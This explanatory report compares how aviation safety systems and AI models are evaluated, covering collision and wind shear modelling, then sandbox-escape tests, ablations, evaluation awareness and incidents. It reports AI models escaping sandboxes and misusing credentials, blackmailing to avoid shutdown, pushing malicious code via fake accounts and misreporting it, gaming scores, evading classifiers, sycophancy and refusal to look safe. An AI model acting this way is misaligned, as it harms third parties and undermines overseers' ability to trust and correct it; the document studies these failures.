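As with other overlapping measures, the reduction credited to each layer depends on the order in which the layers are added. Ground systems are the most effective layer by themselves, but the study adds them last, so they remove less than airborne systems.

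The overlap also affects decisions about equipment. If every airliner carried predictive radar, Hallowell and Cho estimate that training and airborne systems would together remove 91% of the accident cost instead of 68%. The ground systems would then have far fewer accidents left to prevent, and their safety benefit would drop from about $750 million to roughly $210 million or less. That might barely cover the cost of running the existing ground systems until 2032, which is about $170 million. The ground systems would still save about $230 million in delays. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Analysis of operational alternatives to the Terminal Doppler Weather Radar (TDWR)* (2007) adds that airborne radar does not cover a wide enough area to route aircraft away from affected runways in advance.

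Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the layers fail independently at any one airport. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airborne radar and a ground radar each miss 10% of microbursts. Both will miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same dry microbursts, in which case the second radar detects none that the first missed. Calculating each airport separately accounts for dry microbursts being more common at some airports, but not for both radars missing the same one.

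The formula also omits the chance that pilots ignore an electronic warning, as do the Volpe Center's reconstructions of terrain accidents, though it does include a chance that pilots fail to recognise a microburst by sight. If crews acted on only 80% of warnings from ground-based systems, those systems would remove 67% of the remaining cost instead of 84%, leaving about twice as much.

Hallowell and Cho checked their model against accident rates from three overlapping periods with different levels of protection. For each period, they worked backwards to the rate airlines would have had without protection. The three estimates were close, at 0.104 to 0.117 accidents per million operations (take-offs and landings). This supports the model's total for airlines, but the last period provides little evidence because it would include so few accidents. At about 14 million airline operations a year,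 the unprotected rate implies some 20 accidents from 1995 to 2007. If protection prevented 95% of them, one would remain, and a second accident would have doubled the estimate for that period. The results for air taxis and private aircraft varied much more.

### Measured and judged inputs

The models draw on far more data than accident counts do, but not for every step.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
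| How often aircraft come close, and on what paths | Measured from radar |
| What TCAS advises in each encounter | Calculated with the software that aircraft carry |
| Whether and how crews follow TCAS | Assumed, although monitoring shows wide variation |
| How a fall in near collisions affects actual collisions | Assumed to reduce them in the same proportion |
| How often microbursts occur | Measured at about 20 airports, then estimated elsewhere from lightning and cloud height |
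| How often pilots recognise a visible microburst | Judged to be 50% |
| Whether crews act on electronic wind shear warnings | Assumed |
| Share of airliners with predictive radar | Estimated at 63%, then assumed constant until 2032 |

Most of the judgements in these simulations are about people, and the measurements are mainly of aircraft and weather. Simulating more encounters makes the result more precise but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about crews. With half a million encounters, the result depends much less on chance than on whether 90% or 75% of crews follow the advice.

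Modelling can still reveal a danger before it shows up in accident records. According to Espindle and colleagues, European analysts discovered the weakness in TCAS's reversal logic through simulations in early 2000. That was a year before a near collision over Japan, in which the weakness probably played a part, and more than two years before the Überlingen collision. After Überlingen, monitoring of European airspace identified ten cases of the problem, including that accident, and the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol estimated that the flaw would cause a collision there about once every four years. Confirming that estimate from collision counts would have taken decades.

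## Safety trends across releases of AI models

AI developers also rely on simulated danger, putting a model in many variations of a staged situation where it could misbehave and comparing the results with those of earlier models. These tests record the model's own responses, whereas engineers who simulate a near collision have to assume how the crew will respond. However, the model may respond differently outside a test.

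In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, measured a large improvement across releases. It tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. Agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. Anthropic weakened the sandbox in more than 1,800 scenarios and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

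The rate fell by 92% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, from about 700 cases to 56, so chance is a much smaller concern than it was in the comparison of 17 terrain accidents with two. But chance could easily produce the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, which is only about four scenarios.

### Reaching outside and misusing what is there

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test. Siren gives an agent a routine software task in one of 26 weakened sandboxes and places something useful just outside, such as a password, a file or an imitation internet service. Nobody tells the agent it may leave. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first so the agent cannot do real damage.

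Anthropic counts reaching outside separately from misaligned use, which means using what is available in ways that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Mythos 5 engaged in misaligned use in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For the four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5), the rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%.

These four models still reached outside the boundary in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but at most about one in 13 of those cases ended in misaligned use. The problem has therefore almost disappeared if only misuse counts, but it persists if every crossing does.

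Anthropic ran all six models on the same set of more than 1,700 Siren scenarios, which avoids a common weakness of trends across releases, that the test changes between models. However, the scenarios share only 26 sandboxes and many are similar, so the results are less certain than those of 1,700 independent trials. Future scores may be harder to interpret because Anthropic now runs Siren before each release to help decide what to fix. Later models may do well partly because their developers used this test to guide their fixes. The same doubt applies to replays of past accidents with EGPWS.

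Mythos 5 is also a low baseline. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which an AI system probes a model for many kinds of bad behaviour, it did worse overall than both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. A comparison that began with Opus 5 might show a smaller improvement. Accident counts that start in an unusually bad period can exaggerate improvements in aviation safety in the same way.

### What changed between the models

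*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models improved. Anthropic's researchers think the models may have benefited from the training examples they learn to imitate and from practice at respecting boundaries during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the results it scores highly. They also think other factors may have played a part.

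The system cards, Anthropic's published reports on each model's tests, do little to narrow this down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with stricter and looser safeguards) names broad sources of training data, such as public web pages and text written by other models. It describes the later training only as rigorous and aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the next card's training section and earlier ones. Analysts of GPWS at least knew when airlines had to install it, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these cards which training changes first went into which model.

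The models' capabilities and the safeguards around them also changed in the same releases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, although Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

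Those safeguards cannot explain the Siren results, because Anthropic switched them off for every model. In real use, they would make any count of misbehaviour harder to interpret, as would changes to the instructions that products give their models. In Siren, adding a few sentences that stated the sandbox's limits made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it, with no retraining. If a company added such sentences when it released a better-trained model, its incident reports could not show how much each change contributed.

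### Safety scores and general ability

A model may also score better on a safety test simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on knowledge and reasoning tests into a single capability score for each model, then measured how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Results on many of the benchmarks rose closely with it, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

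An earlier Claude result shows how this could happen. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates at which models "hacked" tasks on a computer desktop, meaning they took an improper shortcut. When the prompt told them not to, Mythos Preview did so in 3.8% of cases, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6. The difference could come from better training against shortcuts, but it could also come from greater capability, because a more capable model needs shortcuts less. More reliable instruction following could also explain it, because it would make a model obey a ban on shortcuts more often, regardless of how often it takes them when the prompt doesn't mention them.

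For the same release, Anthropic changed the behavioural audit by adding sandboxed access to real computer tools for its 2,300 sessions. Unless Anthropic reran the older models with those tools, a difference between their published scores and the new model's would partly reflect the change in the test.

Greater ability could improve or worsen the sandbox results. A more capable model can more often finish the task with what it has, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani note that it is also better at finding ways out. The pattern across models suggests that ability is not the main explanation. Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, was among those with misaligned use of 1.6% or less. It is presumably less capable than Mythos 5, which had a rate at least 16 times as high.

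Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, whose system cards are dated three weeks apart in September 2026, offer a closer comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes its ability to do AI research as equal to or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, and its results on biological and chemical tests as only modestly different. Yet misaligned use fell about eightfold or more from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5. Something other than general ability probably caused most of that drop, but it could as easily be a difference in training between the Mythos and Opus lines as a new safety technique.

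### A disagreement about the cause

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have published different views on why newer models behave better. Their disagreement grew out of an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests were off.

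In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and searched for software that the target might use. It chose a project by a real developer unconnected to the test, submitted malicious code to it, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted it, and AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

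XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) counts 122 test runs with seven models. Ten of the runs included actions on the real internet that went beyond what the testers had allowed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The tenth case was apparently among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

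Anthropic and AISI each investigated further, using different methods, and both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved aggressively far less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training, meaning training to act as intended and respect limits, may have contributed to the decline. AISI said it could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised the test.

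Anthropic says only that a broad category of training may have contributed, so even if AISI's doubt proved unfounded, nobody would know which technique had worked.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It has no close equivalent in accident statistics, since the force of a crash doesn't depend on whether the crew expects it. Pilots in a simulator are a better comparison, because they know an alarm is likely.

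*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that this recognition has become more common in Claude models. Anthropic examines each model's internal activity during the behavioural audit and scores every transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Opus 5 reached that level in 32% of transcripts and Mythos 5.2 in 43%. The table shows the available figures for the models in the sandbox tests.

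| Model | Used outside material (first sandbox test) | Misaligned use (Siren) | Awareness shaped a choice (audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 12.7% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% | 43% |

The largest fall in misbehaviour did not coincide with the largest rise in awareness, as it should have if awareness were producing the better scores. Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, awareness rose by one percentage point while misaligned use fell about eightfold or more. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, awareness rose by seven points, but results on the first sandbox test barely changed. This is evidence against AISI's explanation for these tests, but it is not decisive. The awareness figures come from the audit, and a password just outside a broken sandbox may look more like a test than a typical audit scenario does.

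Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *s* of the scenarios, its measured rate is *r* × (1 − *s*). With *s* at 43%, Mythos 5.2's measured rate of 3.1% implies an underlying rate of 5.4%, only about a seventh of the 39% for Mythos 5. For awareness to explain the whole fall, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise at least 92% of the scenarios as tests and behave well in all of those.

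Recognition that frequent is compatible with the audit figure of 43%. That figure covers only transcripts in which Anthropic tied awareness of the test to a concrete choice, so Mythos 5.2 may have recognised the test in others too. It may also recognise sandbox scenarios more often than those in the audit.

The calculation also assumes that awareness always improves behaviour, but the July incident suggests otherwise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Results for other developers' models were similar but less pronounced.

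If some models behave worse when they think they are being tested, the 39% for Mythos 5 could overstate how often it would misbehave in real work, while the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 could understate it. The true improvement would then be smaller than measured. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real. In July, the model's mistaken conclusion that its targets were not real did not protect them.

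Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is harder to use as evidence of safety. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

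### Results that got worse

Some safety results worsened over the same months. When Anthropic tested models working as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate. Opus 5.5 may simply comply more readily with requests of every kind, which would lower its score for refusals and raise its score for usefulness. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds to its products, so the released product did not necessarily become easier to misuse.

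Mythos 5.1 also had mixed results. It misbehaved less than Mythos 5 in the audit overall, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, more often following instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. It was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads.

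These reversals are further evidence that general ability does not drive every safety score, since Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were both more capable than their predecessors. They also make it easy to mislead readers by reporting only some of a release's results. Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates of sandbox misuse but the worst record on refusing malicious requests.

With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", although the model had done better than Mythos 5 in the audit. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

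### From a test rate to an incident rate

Like the risk ratio for TCAS, the Siren figures measure what happens once a dangerous situation arises. The number of real incidents also depends on how many tasks agents perform, how often they encounter a way out, and how often something else stops them. If agents performed ten times as many tasks and, being more capable, found a way out twice as often (both figures are invented), there would be about 60% more incidents, even with the roughly 12-fold fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in the first sandbox test.

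Measured rates of misbehaviour are far lower in use than in tests designed to tempt the model. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with those checks disabled. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model). Misaligned use in Siren was more than 1,000 times as common. The two figures are compatible because most ordinary work offers no such temptation and they count different behaviours. But a rate per completion can look tiny when a single task involves many completions, much as an accident rate per mile looks smaller than one per flight.

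### Incidents found by looking for them

Counts of real AI incidents do not rely on artificial tests, but they depend heavily on who looks for incidents and where. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published nine days later, describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

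The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out a set that should have been included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which occurred in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

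Dividing incidents by transcripts gives a rate of one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the last. The models' behaviour was the same in both, but the first search covered transcripts in which Anthropic thought the internet might have been accessible, while the last covered a much broader collection. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would also show a sudden rise in July and August, because companies had started looking for them.

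When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, reported incidents could rise even as behaviour improves, because a newer reviewer may recognise misconduct that an older one missed. Reports could also fall if models become better at concealing what they do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

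All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Fixing that error would prevent a repeat even if the model stayed the same, just as a clearer approach clearance keeps an aircraft away from high ground whether or not it has GPWS. AISI has likewise stopped giving models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Incidents of this kind should therefore become rarer after the summer of 2026, at the same time as Anthropic was releasing the models that did better in its sandbox tests.

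## Controlled tests of single techniques in AI models

A developer that cannot explain a trend across releases can still test one technique at a time. It can save a model partway through training, make two copies, apply the technique to only one, and give both the same tests. An airline that fitted GPWS in 1975 could not also fly the same routes with the same crews without it, so analysts had to use other airlines, other years or simulations to infer what would have happened otherwise.

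One experiment of this kind is an ablation, which removes one ingredient of an AI system's training or safeguards and keeps the rest.

### How an ablation works

Experimenters train one copy of a starting model with all the data and training steps, and a second copy without the data or step they want to study. Leaving out a batch of data also shortens the training, which could itself change the result, so careful experimenters put neutral data in its place. They then give both models the same tests. The difference in scores measures what the omitted data or step adds alongside the rest of the training.

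Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. In an invented example, the rate of misbehaviour varies between such runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points. A fall from 22% to 15% could then easily be chance, but a fall to 3% probably would not be. Training four models with each recipe and comparing the averages would cut the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.8 points. Asking the original two models more questions would not reduce it, because that only measures the same two models more precisely.

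*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents trying to exploit random variation in scores while searching for training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models. The researchers classed 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Honest searches have a milder form of the same problem, because the best of about 150 methods probably owes part of its score to luck and would likely score somewhat lower if retested.

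A model can also learn to pass a particular test without changing much elsewhere, so experimenters hold back some tests during development. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top method still did better than no extra training.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's experiments on how to prevent this. The experiments mainly measured the average rate of misbehaviour in three staged situations, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in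 the training data.

The table shows how different training data affected Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

| Added training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the AI also reasoning about its ethics and values | About 3% |
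| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Three million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The advice data, without a step that improves the users' questions | 2% |
| The advice data, without a step that rewrites the answers | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though every example showed the AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour had a far larger effect. Part of that difference could have come from the amount of data, so Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. Transcripts that give reasons may still be longer, so this check does not completely separate the effect of the reasons from that of the extra text.

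The last two rows are ablations. Claude drafted an answer to each user's dilemma, then rewrote the answer to fit Claude's constitution. Without the rewriting, the advice data reduced misbehaviour by three points instead of 21. Rewriting can't be credited with the 18-point difference by itself, because it needs a draft to work on and its value depends on how good that draft is. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these drafts, and Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine some of the steps.

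The broader tests changed which technique looked best. Training on situations close to the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in automated audits, which cover many other situations. The advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the staged situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

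### When a fix hides the problem

A technique can seem to remove a behaviour that the model still shows in situations the test does not cover. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. To counter this, other researchers had proposed mixing harmless examples in with the insecure code.

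With dilution, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the added training data. But when the model was told to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% with only 20% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained at least three models for each mixture, so a single unlucky run does not explain the result. They also found that fixes of this kind often reduced misbehaviour even when a prompt resembled the bad training data. Dilution may therefore deserve some credit, but much less than the results on standard questions suggest.

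Evaluation awareness can distort an ablation's results in a similar way, because the technique itself may make one copy of the model better at recognising tests. If both copies recognise the test equally often, that recognition is less likely to explain the difference in their results.

The developer of OLMo 3, an open model, published saved copies from every stage of training, so outsiders can study how each stage affects the model. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures how often the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The rate was about 1% during initial training, rose when the model learned to imitate examples, collapsed when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. A cleaner comparison is between two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.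 The later version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often.

The post also cites research by AISI and the company Goodfire, which found that this awareness makes models seem safer in tests than they are. Researchers can test the effect directly by adding or deleting a remark about being tested in a model's reasoning, then letting the model continue. Such experiments have given conflicting results. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

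In a later experiment on larger models, Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by rejecting any training method that increased evaluation awareness. They also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would look safe on many tests.

### Changing what a model reads

Most of these experiments adjust a model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, instead trained models from scratch to test whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers varied only the text about AI, then tested whether each model chose an aligned or a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

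The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Replacing most text about AI with an equal amount of other text reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. On a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the added documents reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

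Combining the two techniques worked about as well as adding the documents alone. Filtering therefore gets credit for 14 points if it comes first and almost none if it comes after the documents.

The models then went through identical further training to make them helpful and harmless. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples still chose misaligned actions only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training, although it had done worse before. Testing only before this stage would therefore have wrongly suggested that those documents made the finished model worse.

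Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which was too much computing for Tice and colleagues to repeat. Their error bars show how much the results varied with the wording of the questions, not between training runs. A drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, especially as it recurred on the other questions. The smaller effects are less certain.

### Safeguards outside the model

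A safeguard is much easier to test when it is outside the model and a developer can switch it off without retraining anything. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block those that appear to contain requests for dangerous help.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compares a model with and without an early version of this safeguard. The classifiers blocked many kinds of attack, including strategies they had not been trained on. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

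*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four earlier and later classifier designs, using an unguarded model as the baseline. An attack counts as serious if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions at least half as well as the unguarded model would. The comparison of refusals is less tightly controlled because it uses live traffic from the first week after deployment. If two designs were deployed in different weeks, the requests may have differed as well as the classifier.

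Attackers also adapt to a safeguard, whereas terrain does not change in response to TAWS. Testing old attacks with the classifier on and off measures how well it blocks those attacks, but the number of attacks that succeed once the system is in use depends on what people try next.

### Procedures for teams of agents

Developers can test working procedures in the same way, whereas CAST's experts had to judge from accident reports how much a better checklist or a new cockpit procedure would help. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested different procedures on teams of AI agents, running each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

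In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of those at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs an average of $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

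A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent. The table shows how much each change improved on this basic team, averaged over the five models. The last column gives the share of the gain that disappears after allowing for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change to the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
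|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The gain from group chat was small enough to be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming a safety lead helped much more, though the benefit varied by model. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any part of it, whereas the other agents tended not to fix problems outside their own task.

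The effects of the document and the lead partly overlap. Alone, the document adds 15.2 points and the lead adds 26.4, for a sum of 41.6, but together they add only 31.8. The lead adds 16.6 points for a team that already has the document, and the document adds 5.4 for a team that already has a lead.

The last column suggests that the lead gets agents to test the program and fix it, while the document seems to make them more cautious from the start. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of procedures, because the researchers assigned the procedures but not the testing and fixing, and teams that tested their programs may have differed in other ways too. The AI system that classified the agents' behaviour also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

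The procedures ranked similarly on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but testing and fixing explained less of the difference there. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other developers' models might respond differently.

### From one experiment to a trend across releases

The effect of a technique may depend on the model's size or ability. In the sepsis task, working in a team lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety score by about one point and that of the more capable Mythos Preview by 59. But in the news task, Mythos Preview's score fell the least among the five models, so the problem does not necessarily grow with ability. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original ones, but the original models had at most about seven billion parameters. Kutasov and colleagues worked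 mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

A technique's effect can also depend on the other techniques in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have weakened the training signal that had been limiting this behaviour. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a problem that appeared only when they were combined.

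Different techniques can also produce similar results. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design extra training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on an audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 designed the data with this audit in mind, so the two models may differ more on other tests. Still, the usual training gets much less credit for the 72% when it is compared with a small, well-chosen dataset rather than with no further training.

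Full-scale training is too expensive to repeat routinely, so developers seldom know how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. Some cheaper ablations also rely on single runs. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results, the best score on one kind of misbehaviour fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. When they removed the agents' survey of earlier research, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The two starting scores differ by 6.1 percentage points, about as much as the first effect (6.2 points), and the researchers call the results only suggestive.

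A large effect in an experiment also does not establish that the technique caused an improvement between two releases. Anthropic says it has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Opus 4.5, alongside many other changes to data, training tasks and rewards. If it also used them for Mythos 5, the use of these methods alone cannot explain why Mythos 5.2 did so much better than Mythos 5 in the sandbox tests. Anthropic might have used more or better data of the same kind in the later model, but an ablation on Sonnet 4 cannot show whether it did.

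Fixing one kind of misbehaviour may also leave others in place. A year after the first blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Staged rollouts and factorial designs

Some of these gaps would narrow if developers released changes in a way that allowed comparison, such as a staged rollout, in which some users or regions get a change before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies one at the petition site Change.org, where users in the United States, Britain and Canada got an AI writing tool 11 weeks before those in Australia. Australia can serve as the comparison, as the rest of Alaska did for the Delta.

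When a change reaches everyone at once, there is no unaffected group for comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies programmers whose employer had ordered them to double their output. It estimates the effect of AI from the different dates on which they began using it, but gives no separate estimate for the order, which applied to everyone from the same day.

Software companies routinely release a new version to a few users first, but this rarely isolates the effect of one safety technique. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), about a search engine's ranking system, reports that the live test combined so many changes that nobody could credit the result to any one of them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes making such trial releases a formal step when a model's data are changing, and notes that researchers have rarely studied this use formally. A trial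 must also measure the relevant behavior. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who liked it, but had no specific test for sycophancy.

A developer could test one technique by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model that differ only in that technique. AI systems produce enough outputs to make this practical even for rare misbehaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in one output in 10,000 and a technique halves the rate. Detecting this with 80% probability would take about 470,000 outputs in each group, assuming that the outputs are independent and that monitoring catches the misbehaviour. The comparable trial in Alaska would have taken about 50 years. Withholding a safeguard that probably works exposes some users to extra risk, but the developer could limit this by delaying the safeguard only briefly for a randomly chosen group.

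A factorial design tests every combination of techniques. With four techniques, each either present or absent, there are 16 versions. Each technique is present in eight and absent from the other eight, so researchers can use the same runs to measure all four effects and how they interact. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams, running all 16 combinations of four team characteristics 100 times each and dividing the credit by Shapley value. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) applies a factorial design to AI safety, but varies the questions given to models instead of the techniques used to train them.

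For training techniques, the main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Sixteen models like those of Tice and colleagues would take about 320,000 chip-hours, and training each three times would take nearly a million. Leading models are far larger. Developers could test all the combinations on small models, then repeat only the most important comparisons at a larger scale.

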